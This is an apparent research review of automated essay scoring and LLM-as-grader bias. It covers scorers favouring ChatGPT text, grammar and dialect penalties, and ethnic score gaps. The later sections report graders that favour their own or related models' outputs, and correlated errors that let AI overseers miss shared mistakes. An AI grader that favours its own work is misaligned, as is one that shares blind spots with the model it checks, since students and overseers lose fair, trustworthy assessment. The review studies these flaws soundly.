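Zhang and colleagues, who also work at ETS, used seven essay questions from a public collection of essays by American schoolchildren. They gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o a rubric and five student essays with the same score, and asked for new essays that would earn that score. They then fine-tuned a small pretrained neural scorer on either student essays alone or a mix of student and generated essays. The two versions scored new student essays about equally well, although results varied between questions. More training data made little difference beyond about 1,000 essays.

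*On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts* (Badola, Zhang and Li, 2026) used generated essays to supplement those by Asian, Black, Hispanic and other under-represented students. The scorer trained only on student essays gave all groups higher scores than the human raters had, by 0.15 standard deviations overall. Adding generated essays to the training data reduced that difference to between −0.01 and 0.06. QWK rose from 0.826 to 0.833 at best. Badola and colleagues chose their final models using the same 2,000 essays on which they reported these results, so the small gain in QWK might not hold on new essays. They tested the scorers only on student essays.

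Other groups also report success using generated essays where real ones are scarce. *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) trained a language model to produce essays with marked errors like those of English learners. On one dataset, scorers trained on these essays matched or slightly outperformed scorers trained on real ones, although the generated essays still had problems such as repetition and inconsistent meaning.

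None of this shows that training on generated essays would fix score inflation, and the way researchers label those essays could make it worse. Badola and colleagues assumed that each essay deserved the score they had asked the model to aim for. If GPT-4o is asked for a 6 and produces a polished essay with weak arguments that a rater would give a 4, the scorer learns to give such essays a 6.

Human ratings would avoid this. Wolfe and Barber (2026), in *Calibrating Generative AI to Produce Realistic Essays for Data Augmentation*, had people score simulated versions of student essays and found that the prompting method affected how well the simulations preserved the quality of the originals. Zhong and colleagues already have human scores for 2,000 generated essays, and ETS could add these scored essays to e-rater's training data.

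But even with correct labels, a retrained scorer could learn to recognise GPT-4o's long words and short passages and subtract about 0.65 points, because e-rater's features separate human from generated essays so well. That would correct GPT-4o's average without measuring its arguments any better, and it would also lower the scores of people who write that way.

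## Neural scorers that rate GPT essays above human ones

Pretrained neural scorers are harder to inspect than e-rater and may have their own bias. They start from a language model such as BERT, which learned from some of the same kinds of text as the models behind ChatGPT, so they might favour ChatGPT's essays because the wording resembles their training text. In *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation*, Marialena Bevilacqua and colleagues test how such scorers treat generated text. They trained seven scorers on human essays alone, then used them to score essays by both people and ChatGPT.

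### Seven scorers trained on human essays

The 15,437 human essays came from two collections. ASAP supplied 12,977 essays by American students in grades 7 to 10, and the First Certificate in English (FCE), an exam for upper-intermediate learners, supplied 2,460. Both collections include scores from human raters. Bevilacqua and colleagues gave ChatGPT each of the same questions ten times, in a new conversation each time. GPT-3.5 wrote 1,537 essays. GPT-4 wrote 1,486, because it didn't answer two of the questions.

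Three of the scorers were feature-based. They used measurements such as sentence length, along with lists that sort words into categories, and each applied a different statistical method (KNN, SVR or XGBoost). Two were older neural networks, CNN and GRU, which represent each word by the same 100 numbers wherever it appears. The other two were pretrained neural scorers built from BERT and RoBERTa, a later version of BERT trained on more text. Their representation of a word depends on the words around it.

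Bevilacqua and colleagues trained each scorer separately on the two collections and tested it on human essays that it hadn't seen:

| Scorer | Type | QWK on ASAP | QWK on FCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Pretrained | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| BERT | Pretrained | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| CNN | Older neural | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| GRU | Older neural | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| KNN | Feature-based | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| SVR | Feature-based | 0.61 | 0.05 |
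| XGBoost | Feature-based | 0.57 | 0.09 |

BERT and RoBERTa agreed most closely with the raters on both collections, although their lead over the older neural scorers on ASAP was small. None of the scorers did well on FCE, possibly because it has far fewer essays to learn from. BERT's correlation with the FCE raters was 0.52, well above its QWK of 0.31, so it was better at ranking the essays than at matching the level and spread of the raters' scores.

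The weak FCE results matter because most of the generated essays answer FCE questions, as only eight of the 68 questions come from ASAP. In contrast, 84% of the human essays answer ASAP questions.

### Which scorers favoured ChatGPT

Bevilacqua and colleagues put all the scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared the averages using a statistical model that adjusts for essay length and the collection each question came from. BERT gave GPT-3.5's essays an average of 0.78 and the human essays 0.68, and RoBERTa also scored the generated essays higher. The older scorers rated the human essays higher. XGBoost gave the human essays about 0.72 and GPT-3.5's about 0.65, and the gap for SVR was similar. CNN and GRU scored the human essays 0.15 to 0.25 higher than the generated ones.

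BERT's typical error on a single ASAP essay was 0.12, slightly more than the gap of 0.10 between its two averages. But each average covers more than a thousand essays, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The adjustment for length has a large effect on these results. Before it, on the ASAP questions, scorers of all three types typically gave ChatGPT's essays higher scores than the raters had given the students' essays. ChatGPT tends to write more than students do, and length explains far more of the variation in scores than anything else in the statistical model. An adjustment this large can reverse a comparison. Suppose a scorer adds 0.10 for every extra 100 words:

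| | Average length | Average score | Score adjusted to 150 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 150 words | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| ChatGPT | 300 words | 0.68 | 0.53 |

ChatGPT is ahead by 0.08 before the adjustment for length and behind by 0.07 after it. A teacher who wants to know what score a ChatGPT essay would get in practice needs the unadjusted comparison. The adjusted one is more useful for testing whether a scorer responds to anything besides length. BERT still scored ChatGPT's essays higher after the adjustment, so extra words alone don't explain the gap.

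The results also varied by genre. In this table, a point is 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1:

| Genre | Average of the scorers | BERT and RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a reading passage | GPT-3.5 nearly 10 points higher | GPT-3.5 about 10 points higher |
| Narrative | About equal | GPT-3.5 about 15 points higher |
| Argument | Humans 7 to 17 points higher | GPT-3.5 considerably higher |
| Comment, letter and suggestion | Humans 7 to 17 points higher | Fairly close |

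Every scorer rated ChatGPT's responses to reading passages above human ones, including the scorers that favoured human essays overall. The older scorers marked ChatGPT down most clearly on arguments, letters, comments and suggestions. The last three genres appear only in FCE, where the older scorers' agreement with raters was little better than chance. Their overall preference for human writing may therefore be weak evidence of its quality.

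When Bevilacqua and colleagues added GPT-4's essays, BERT and RoBERTa still scored the generated text above human text, but by a smaller margin than for GPT-3.5. But BERT scored GPT-4's essays higher than GPT-3.5's for responses, narratives, letters and suggestions, and lower for arguments and comments.

### Familiar text, missing words or better essays

Bevilacqua and colleagues suggest that vocabulary could explain part of the difference between the scorers. The older ones depend on features and word representations fixed in advance, so a word outside their vocabulary may add nothing to an essay's score. BERT splits unfamiliar words into smaller pieces, so it can represent almost any word. This might explain why CNN and GRU gave ChatGPT low scores, but it doesn't explain why BERT scored ChatGPT above people. A fixed vocabulary could also lower the students' scores, since it would often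 lack their misspelt words.

Familiarity bias may also explain the higher scores. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and a large collection of books, and RoBERTa was also trained on news and other web text. The early GPT models were trained on similar sources. Bevilacqua and colleagues acknowledge that the training data for GPT-3.5 and later models are largely unknown, and that the overlapping sources probably make up a smaller share of those data.

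BERT has to learn from scored essays which writing to score highly, so familiarity alone wouldn't raise a score. But it could learn from student essays to reward predictable sentences, much as other scorers learn to reward error-free ones. ChatGPT's prose is even more predictable than the students', so the scorer could have a familiarity bias without having seen a generated essay in training.

ChatGPT's essays could also be better than the human ones. BERT and RoBERTa were the most accurate scorers on human writing, so they may have detected quality in ChatGPT's essays that the other scorers missed. The GPT-4 results count slightly against this explanation, because GRE raters scored GPT-4's essays a little above GPT-3.5's, and a scorer that tracked quality might be expected to do the same. But the difference was small, and the ASAP and FCE tasks differ from the GRE's.

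### What the attention weights can show

Bevilacqua and colleagues looked for signs of familiarity in BERT's attention weights, which determine how much each word in a text contributes to BERT's representation of the others. They picked the words whose frequency differed most between human and GPT-3.5 essays and averaged the attention each one received.

Nearly every word that appeared in both human and ChatGPT essays received more attention in the human ones. Bevilacqua and colleagues think this is because BERT's final training used human essays. ChatGPT's essays were also longer, which could lower their average attention per word on its own. Attention weights add up to one across the words in a text, so the average word in a 300-word essay receives half as much as the average word in a 150-word essay.

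Bevilacqua and colleagues then looked at words that appeared only in ChatGPT's essays. These included names such as "bronte" and "hastings" and literary terms such as "characterizations" and "intricacy". The words found only in human essays were often informal, such as "crappy" and "goofy". BERT gave noticeable attention to some of ChatGPT's words even though they did not appear in the scored essays it was trained on. They suggest this may reflect its earlier training on Wikipedia and books.

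This is weak evidence of bias. Attention doesn't show whether a word raised or lowered the score, and a model would likely give some attention to any meaningful word. BERT must also use its earlier training to interpret any word that is missing from the scored essays, whether a student or a chatbot wrote it. A more direct test would replace "intricacy" with "complexity" in the same essay and measure the change in score. But a preference for formal words could be legitimate, since a teacher might also mark down "crappy" in an essay about a novel.

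### No human scores for the generated essays

Bevilacqua and colleagues didn't have people score the ChatGPT essays, partly because they thought that attitudes to automation might bias the ratings. Without those scores, the gap between 0.78 and 0.68 can't separate familiarity bias from better writing. The same result from BERT would mean very different things depending on what qualified raters thought of the essays:

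| Raters' average for GPT-3.5's essays | BERT's average | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 0.78 | BERT inflates the scores by 0.10 |
| 0.78 | 0.78 | BERT is right on average |
| 0.85 | 0.78 | BERT scores the essays 0.07 too low |

Human readers sometimes prefer generated essays by a wide margin. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, analysed the scores that three university students of Korean gave to 30 Korean argumentative essays. Schoolchildren had written six of the essays, and GPT-4o and three other models had written the rest. On a 100-point rubric, the models' essays averaged 71.79 and the children's 53.44. All three readers gave the models' essays the higher average.

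About 45% of the gap came from two of the 16 criteria, spelling conventions and a suitably formal register. Every reader gave every generated essay full marks for spelling. Even without these two criteria, the models would have been about ten points ahead, so the readers weren't rewarding only clean, formal prose. The children had the highest average for creative content, 4.44 points against 0.56 to 2.78 for the four models, though the readers agreed poorly on that criterion.

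The gap also depended on the children's age. It was 24.75 points for elementary-school essays but only 8.63 for high-school essays. These figures are rough because there were only two human essays at each level, but a claim that a model writes better than humans can rest on a comparison with young children. Bevilacqua and colleagues compared ChatGPT with young students and language learners, so even a fair scorer might have put ChatGPT ahead.

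Park and Han's readers weren't fully blind to the source of the essays. They had helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch were generated, and they guessed the source of each new essay as they scored it. Their scores therefore support the view that ChatGPT's essays may have been better than the human ones, but can't show how much of the gap in BERT's scores reflected a real difference in quality.

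### Why the e-rater result can still be right

These results don't necessarily conflict with those for the GRE, because the two studies made different comparisons. Zhong and colleagues found that e-rater, which is feature-based, gave generated essays higher scores than human raters gave the same essays. Bevilacqua and colleagues compared a scorer's average for generated essays with its average for a different set of essays, written by people, and the feature-based scorers rated the generated essays lower.

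The two comparisons are related by simple arithmetic. If each gap is the average for generated essays minus the average for human essays, then:

scorer's gap = raters' gap + inflation on generated essays − inflation on human essays

A scorer can therefore inflate generated essays and still rank them below human ones:

| | Raters' average | Scorer's average | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human essays | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
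| Generated essays | 3.0 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

Here the raters' gap is −1.5, and inflation of 0.8 narrows it to −0.7. The scorer overrates the generated essays but still scores the human essays higher.

This shows that the studies are compatible, but it doesn't show that XGBoost or SVR inflated ChatGPT's scores. Neither study has all four averages. Zhong and colleagues have both kinds of score for the generated essays but neither for their 200 human essays. Bevilacqua and colleagues have both for the human essays but only the scorers' averages for the generated ones.

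Feature-based scorers also differ in what they reward. Hao attributes e-rater's inflated scores to clean language, which several of its features reward. The features that Bevilacqua and colleagues describe for XGBoost and SVR mainly measure word categories and length, so flawless grammar may have raised ChatGPT's scores less. Bevilacqua and colleagues also adjusted for length, while Zhong and colleagues used e-rater's scores unadjusted. Someone choosing a feature-based scorer therefore can't assume from either study that it will favour or penalise chatbots.

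### Newer tests of familiarity

Search engines offer a cleaner test of familiarity, because researchers can change a document's wording while keeping its meaning almost the same. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) studied six search models built from pretrained language models such as BERT. These models score how relevant a document is to a query. Earlier research had found that they tended to rank text rewritten by a language model above the human original.

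Wang and colleagues had Llama 2 rewrite documents at several temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Lower temperatures produced more predictable text, with lower perplexity, which got higher relevance scores. For one search model, the correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8 on all three document collections. Human annotators found few differences in quality between the versions, so better writing is unlikely to explain the higher scores.

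They also estimated how much perplexity itself affects the score. Their method first predicts each document's perplexity from whether a person or Llama 2 wrote it, then relates the score to the predicted perplexity. With only two kinds of author, the estimate amounts to a ratio:

effect of perplexity = (average score of rewrites − average score of originals) ÷ (average perplexity of rewrites − average perplexity of originals)

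If the rewrites scored 2 points higher and their perplexity was 10 units lower, the estimated effect would be −0.2 points per unit of perplexity. The estimate was negative in 16 of 18 combinations of search model and collection, and statistically significant in ten of those. Wang and colleagues describe the effect as relatively weak. The estimate also includes the effects of everything else that rewriting changes, including any improvement in clarity, so the temperature experiment is better evidence that predictability matters.

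They attribute the effect to how developers build these models. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that changes that make a document's words easier for the model to predict also tend to raise the document's relevance score. The proof is about search models, and essay scorers learn a different task. But both kinds of model start from models like BERT, so the result makes familiarity bias in essay scorers more plausible.

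If essay scorers reward low perplexity, most chatbots will benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that essays from all ten of their models had lower perplexity than the human essays, as measured by GPT-2. GPT-4o's and Gemini's essays had slightly higher perplexity than those of the older models, so the benefit could shrink as models change.

Wang and colleagues also propose subtracting the estimated effect of perplexity from each score. This usually reduced accuracy only slightly, but on a collection of scientific articles it turned the RoBERTa search model's strong preference for rewritten documents into an equally strong preference for the originals. A similar correction might be risky for essays. Spelling mistakes also make text less predictable, so the correction could give a student extra points for making them.

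In *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (Oketch, Lalor and colleagues, 2025), some of the researchers behind the original essay study repeated the comparison with five large language models as graders. These graders scored ASAP and FCE essays written by people and by five language models. In 24 of the 25 pairings of grader and writer, the generated essays averaged higher than the human ones. The exception was Llama 3 grading Qwen2.5, whose essays averaged 0.484, compared with 0.520 for the human essays. The widest gap was in GPT-4's scores, which averaged 0.787 for GPT-4o's essays and 0.536 for human essays.

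The preference for generated text is therefore not limited to BERT and RoBERTa, but this study also lacks human ratings of the generated essays. It doesn't adjust for length, so longer answers could explain some of the gap. The published agreement figures are also hard to interpret. Oketch and colleagues report a QWK of 0.96 for GPT-4 on human essays but a correlation of only 0.55, even though QWK can't be higher than a positive correlation calculated from the same scores. They may have calculated the two statistics on different scales. ASAP's scales range from 0–3 to 0–60, so pooling the raw scores would make agreement look high even if a grader did little more than use the right scale for each question.

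Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, cite the 2025 journal version of the original finding as evidence of a known bias that leads essay scorers based on large language models to tend to favour GPT text. They used GPT-5 to measure essays and tried to limit the bias by focusing on how much the scores varied instead of how high they were. This works if the bias adds the same amount to every generated essay, because adding a constant doesn't change the variation, but it doesn't work if there is also a ceiling effect, which reduces the variation among high scores.

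## Chatbots as graders of chatbot text

An LLM grader doesn't need a collection of scored essays and can work from any rubric, so a company can add one to a writing product fairly easily. Grammarly's AI Grader and CoGrader grade against a teacher's rubric, and researchers use similar prompts to compare chatbots. These graders can assess things an error count leaves out, such as whether the evidence supports a claim. But the grader may be the same model that wrote the text, or a closely related one.

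### From a rubric to a number

The prompt for an LLM grader usually asks for the score in a fixed format. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, Danve and Shaw, 2026), for example, the prompt gave the subject, the question, the student's answer and a description of the scores from 1 to 10. The model had to reply with a whole number and a short justification.

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. When it reaches the score, it might give "3" a probability of 20%, "4" 50% and "5" 30%. The software can simply take the likeliest score, 4. It can also weight each score by its probability:

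3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.3 = 4.1

The weighted version can separate two essays that would otherwise both get a 4. Neither version requires the model to add up marks for each part of the rubric. The rubric, like everything else in the prompt, affects the score only by changing the probabilities. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token, makes the scores more repeatable, but *GPT-4 shows comparable performance to human examiners in ranking open-text answers* notes that GPT-4's output can still vary.

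Researchers often show the grader two texts and ask which is better. The order of the texts can decide the result. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that swapping the order of two news summaries reversed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% and Llama 2's 89%. Careful studies therefore run each comparison in both orders and average the results.

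### Judging content

The best argument for LLM graders is that they respond to a text's content. An LLM grader can lower the score of an essay that contradicts itself, even if the grammar is perfect.

Wang, Makarova and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 on 141 literature reviews by graduate students who spoke English as a second language. Experts had scored each review from 1 to 10 on nine criteria, including the choice of sources, the use of citations and the logic of the structure. Between 59% and 88% of a model's scores, depending on the model, were within one point of those given by the expert it matched best. Agreement was relatively good on the choice and use of sources, which error-density scores don't cover, and poor on the use of connecting words.

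Agreement within one point is a fairly easy test here, because both the experts and the models gave most reviews scores close to their own averages. The reviews had never been public, though, so the models can't have seen them in training.

Studies in other subjects provide similar evidence. In *Beyond Red Pen*, ChatGPT's scores for dermatology students' reflective assignments correlated with human assessors' scores at 0.68 for clinical reasoning and 0.73 for how well the students reflected on their experience. Jadhav and colleagues found that two models gave correct answers in mathematics and programming almost the same score whether the wording was formal or full of slang, which a grader that judged only surface features couldn't do.

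LLM graders may also rely less on length than people do. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) reports a correlation between essay length and score of 0.71 for human raters and 0.47 for Llama 3.1 70B on the same American school essays. The lower correlation suggests that the model wasn't just rewarding extra words, but its scores aren't necessarily more accurate, because longer essays may really be better.

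### Severe on grammar, sensitive to the prompt

Kucia and colleagues tested five open-weight models on nearly 40,000 student essays from three collections. Llama 3.1 70B did best on all three, ahead of a version almost six times as large. When it gave each American school essay a single overall score, its QWK with the human scores was 0.60. On essays by English learners that needed six separate scores, its average QWK was only 0.32:

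| Trait | QWK | Average difference from human score (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 0.57 | −0.12 |
| Syntax | 0.41 | −0.48 |
| Vocabulary | 0.28 | −0.55 |
| Phraseology | 0.25 | −0.74 |
| Grammar | 0.20 | −1.04 |
| Conventions (such as spelling and punctuation) | 0.22 | −1.05 |

The model scored grammar and conventions about a point too low. This error was so consistent that five essays were enough to detect it in most combinations of model, trait and prompt for this collection. Kucia and colleagues suggest measuring the error on a small set of human-scored essays and correcting for it.

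They didn't test generated essays, but the pattern could matter a lot for comparisons between people and chatbots. If a grader takes off an extra point for a learner's grammatical errors, a chatbot that makes no errors avoids the deduction, and its lead on grammar would be a point too large. Adding a point to every score wouldn't help, because the chatbot's score was already right.

Kucia and colleagues also compared a short prompt, which gave only the names of the traits and the scale, with a long one that included the full rubric. The full rubric raised Llama 3.1 70B's QWK for overall scores from 0.53 to 0.60 and almost eliminated its tendency to score too low, but it lowered QWK for the six separate scores from 0.32 to 0.24. They suggest that long descriptions of several traits at once may interfere with each other. A company therefore can't assume that pasting a teacher's detailed rubric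 into a prompt will make the grades more accurate.

### Penalties for informal and non-native English

Jadhav and colleagues tested whether chatbots mark answers down for their style. They wrote correct answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then reworded each answer in three ways while trying to keep the content the same, once with grammatical errors, once in informal language and once with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. They instructed the models not to penalise grammar, writing style or informal language.

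Both models penalised them anyway in the essays. These are the average deductions on the ten-point scale:

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Some of the deductions could be fair if the rewriting made an argument less precise, which is more likely to happen by accident in an essay than in a line of algebra. But a deduction of nearly two points is large for a change that was meant to preserve the argument. Chatbots write formal, standard English unless asked not to, so they would rarely lose these points.

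The models' scores had correlations of only 0.32 and 0.34 with the human reference scores. Both figures combine all three subjects, so they don't measure agreement on essays alone. The reference scores ranged only from 7 to 10, which tends to lower a correlation. In mathematics the correlation was about zero because the models gave nearly every answer close to full marks.

### GPT-4o and Asian American students

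Bias can also appear when chatbots grade real student essays. In *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays* (2024), ETS researchers Johnson and Zhang tested GPT-4o as a grader without giving it any example essays. The Hechinger Report, describing their June 2024 draft, reported that GPT-4o gave 13,121 argumentative essays by American students in grades 8 to 12 an average score of 2.8, while human raters using the same guide and six-point scale gave them an average of 3.7.

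Human raters gave Asian American students an average of 4.3, and GPT-4o gave them 3.2, a difference of 1.1 points. For white, Black and Hispanic students, the difference was about 0.9. Neither GPT-4o nor the raters had information about the students' ethnicity, and Johnson and Zhang couldn't explain the extra deduction.

One possible explanation is that GPT-4o compressed the scale. It gave a 6 to only three essays, while the raters gave a 6 to 732, and Asian American students had the highest average. Suppose essays one point apart with human raters were only two-thirds of a point apart with GPT-4o, whoever wrote them. A group 0.6 points above the human average of 3.7 would then be 0.4 points above GPT-4o's average of 2.8, at exactly 3.2. Comparing students with the same human score would show whether any penalty remained. Even if none did, strong writers would still lose marks, and a group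 with more of them would lose more.

Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025) later got a different result in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, where they gave GPT-4o a sample essay for each score and told it how common each score was. On about 5,200 other student essays, its average for Asian and Pacific Islander students wasn't significantly different from the human average, and the differences for all groups were small. The examples may have corrected the severity, although the essays were different too. GPT-4o still bunched its scores, giving too many 3s and 4s and no 6s, when about 30 essays should have received a 6.

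### What counts as self-preference

A model may give its own writing a high score because the writing is good. If GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to Llama 2's, GPT-4 could be biased, or its summaries could be better. The term "self-preference" should therefore cover only the part of the preference that remains when the texts are equally good.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate earned from unearned preference. Suppose a model compares 100 of its own answers with answers from another model, and independent evidence shows which is better:

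| | Comparisons | Grader picks its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Its own answer is better | 60 | 54 |
| Its own answer is worse | 40 | 16 |

The grader picks its own answer 70 times, although that answer is better only 60 times. Of those 70 picks, 54 are correct and so are no sign of bias. The other 16 might be, but they could also be ordinary mistakes, because a model that answered a question badly may be a poor judge of other answers to it.

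Roytburg and colleagues therefore add a control. They take the 40 questions on which the grader's own answer was worse, and replace it with another model's answer that was also worse. If the grader picks the substitute 14 times, most of its 16 wrong choices had nothing to do with who wrote the answer. Self-preference is the difference:

16/40 − 14/40 = 5 percentage points

### Recognising its own writing

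Panickssery and colleagues asked whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. They took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise them. They then showed each model its own summary alongside one by another model or a person, and asked it to pick either the better summary or the one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time.

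People didn't rate the summaries in this experiment, but bias can be detected without their ratings by adding together the support that two models give their own summaries. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries 60% support against GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own 55% against GPT-4's. If both models applied the same standard, the total would be 100%. Here it is 115%, so at least one model must be favouring its own work or the kind of writing it produces. Every pair of models in the experiment had a total above 100%.

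After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could recognise their own summaries more than 90% of the time. The better a model became at this, the more strongly it preferred its own summaries. This is consistent with recognition causing the preference, but Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove it.

They also labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one of the two collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring whichever summary bore their own name. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found a similar effect without naming any model. Graders gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as someone else's, regardless of who had produced it. When they graded without labels, the self-preference disappeared. Hiding the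 author from the grader is therefore a simple precaution, although it can't hide a familiar writing style.

### Preferring predictable text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared models' choices with human votes. They used a collection of 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two chatbots' answers to a question and vote for the better one. Their measure is:

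bias = share of cases where the grader picks its own answer when people preferred it − share where it picks the other answer when people preferred that one

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. The difference between these rates gives it a bias score of 0.52, the highest of eight models. Three models had negative scores, which means they tended to underrate their own answers.

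The 0.52 probably overstates GPT-4's bias, because individual votes can be wrong. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these comparisons. If it was really better in 92% of them and voters made a mistake 5% of the time, more than a third of the votes against GPT-4 would be mistakes. A perfect grader would then agree with 99.5% of the votes for GPT-4 but only 62% of the votes against it, giving it a bias of about 0.37 on this measure. GPT-4's figure is about 0.15 higher than that.

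Wataoka and colleagues then tested whether perplexity could explain the preference. Most of the models they could test favoured more predictable text, several of them more strongly than people did, and the effect was about the same for their own text and other models' text. A model's own writing is usually predictable to it, so a general preference for predictable text would look like self-preference. This resembles the familiarity bias that researchers suspect in scorers built on BERT. But OpenAI didn't provide the figures needed to calculate perplexity for GPT-4, so this explanation remains untested for the model with the largest measured bias.

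### Controls that shrink the effect

When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained across 37,448 comparisons. For example, on a set of general requests to chatbots, Qwen 2.5 7B had a 37.6% chance of choosing its own answer when that answer was worse, and about a 33% chance of choosing another model's worse answer. That leaves a self-preference of 4.9 percentage points.

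Panickssery and colleagues ran one of the four studies. With the control, GPT-4's preference for its own news summaries became negative. It was 18 to 23 points less likely to choose the worse summary when it had written that summary than when another model had. These figures come from only 59 and 104 summaries, and GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, so they aren't conclusive either. Some models kept a large preference. On one test of exam questions, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points.

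Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, controlled for quality differently. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers of 20 other models on a ten-point scale, and Yang and colleagues kept pairs whose scores differed by no more than 0.25 points. They measured how often a model chose its own answer whichever of the two came first, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer in both orders when neither was its own.

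Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answers 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%. Applying the same correction to every model would therefore make some of them less accurate.

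This method's weak point is that two language models decided which answers were equally good. If they slightly undervalued LongCat's answers, a fair preference for those answers would count as bias. Three human experts checked a set of deliberately difficult cases, and their groupings matched the automated ones about 80% of the time.

Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias. They had the grader compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, instead of scoring each answer as a whole. The answer that won on more of these criteria won overall. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in the models where it was substantial.

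Most of this research used summaries, conversations or exam questions, not essays. Oketch and colleagues studied essays but had no human ratings of the generated ones, so it is unknown how much of the graders' preference for them was self-preference.

### Preference for related models

Using a different model as the grader removes self-preference in the strict sense, but the two models may still be related. Developers often train one model on text written by another, and Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects grading in *Preference Leakage*. The newer model may pick up the older one's style, and the older model may then favour the newer one's text when grading it. Li and colleagues also consider graders that descend from the model that wrote the training text, or belong to the same family.

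They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and used each set of answers to train separate copies of two smaller models. The three large models then graded the copies against each other on two collections of questions. Suppose the copy trained by GPT-4o wins 60% of its comparisons when GPT-4o is the grader and 40% when Gemini is. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The preference leakage score is the average of this figure and the equivalent one for the copy trained by Gemini:

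| Large models compared | Copies of Mistral 7B | Copies of Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

A real difference in quality can't explain the high scores, because both graders judged the same answers. The scores near zero in the last row could mean that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 didn't favour their own copies, or that their preferences were so similar that each also favoured the other's. Developers rarely disclose all their training data, so a user often can't find out whether a grader is related to the model it is grading.

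Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured preference within model families. No model graded its own answers, but some graded answers from a larger or smaller model in the same family. An obvious way to measure bias is to check whether Qwen, as a grader, supports Qwen's answers more than other families' answers. By this measure Qwen looked very biased and Yi not at all, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. Awuni and colleagues instead compared how much support the same answers got from different graders:

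| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's grader | Average support from the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 | 54% | 46% |
| Yi 1.5 | 50% | 42% |

Every model family favoured its own answers, by 6.7 percentage points on average. The effect remained after controls for quality, length and human preferences. The predictability of each answer to the grader accounted for about 61% of the effect. This supports Wataoka and colleagues' explanation, though Awuni and colleagues caution that it doesn't establish a cause.

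Models from different families can also be alike. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models judged whether other models' answers to difficult exam questions were correct, without seeing the official answers. Goel and colleagues separately measured how much more often each grader and each model made the same mistakes than their accuracy would predict. Graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. With accuracy held constant, the correlation between similarity and score was between 0.35 and 0.65.

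This is to be expected, because a grader will mark a false statement as correct if it would make the same mistake itself. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. An essay could therefore contain an error that most of the best available graders would miss.

### Why averaging graders helps little

A common response to an unreliable grader is to average several, which works well if their errors are independent. If each grader's scores have a typical error (standard deviation) of s points, and any two graders' errors have a correlation of c, the typical error of the average of k graders is:

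s × √(c + (1 − c) ÷ k)

With s at one point, the results for independent errors and for a correlation of 0.6 are:

| Number of graders | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.79 |

If the graders' errors have a correlation of 0.6, five graders are about as good as one and a half independent ones. Adding more graders cannot bring the typical error below 0.77 times that of a single grader.

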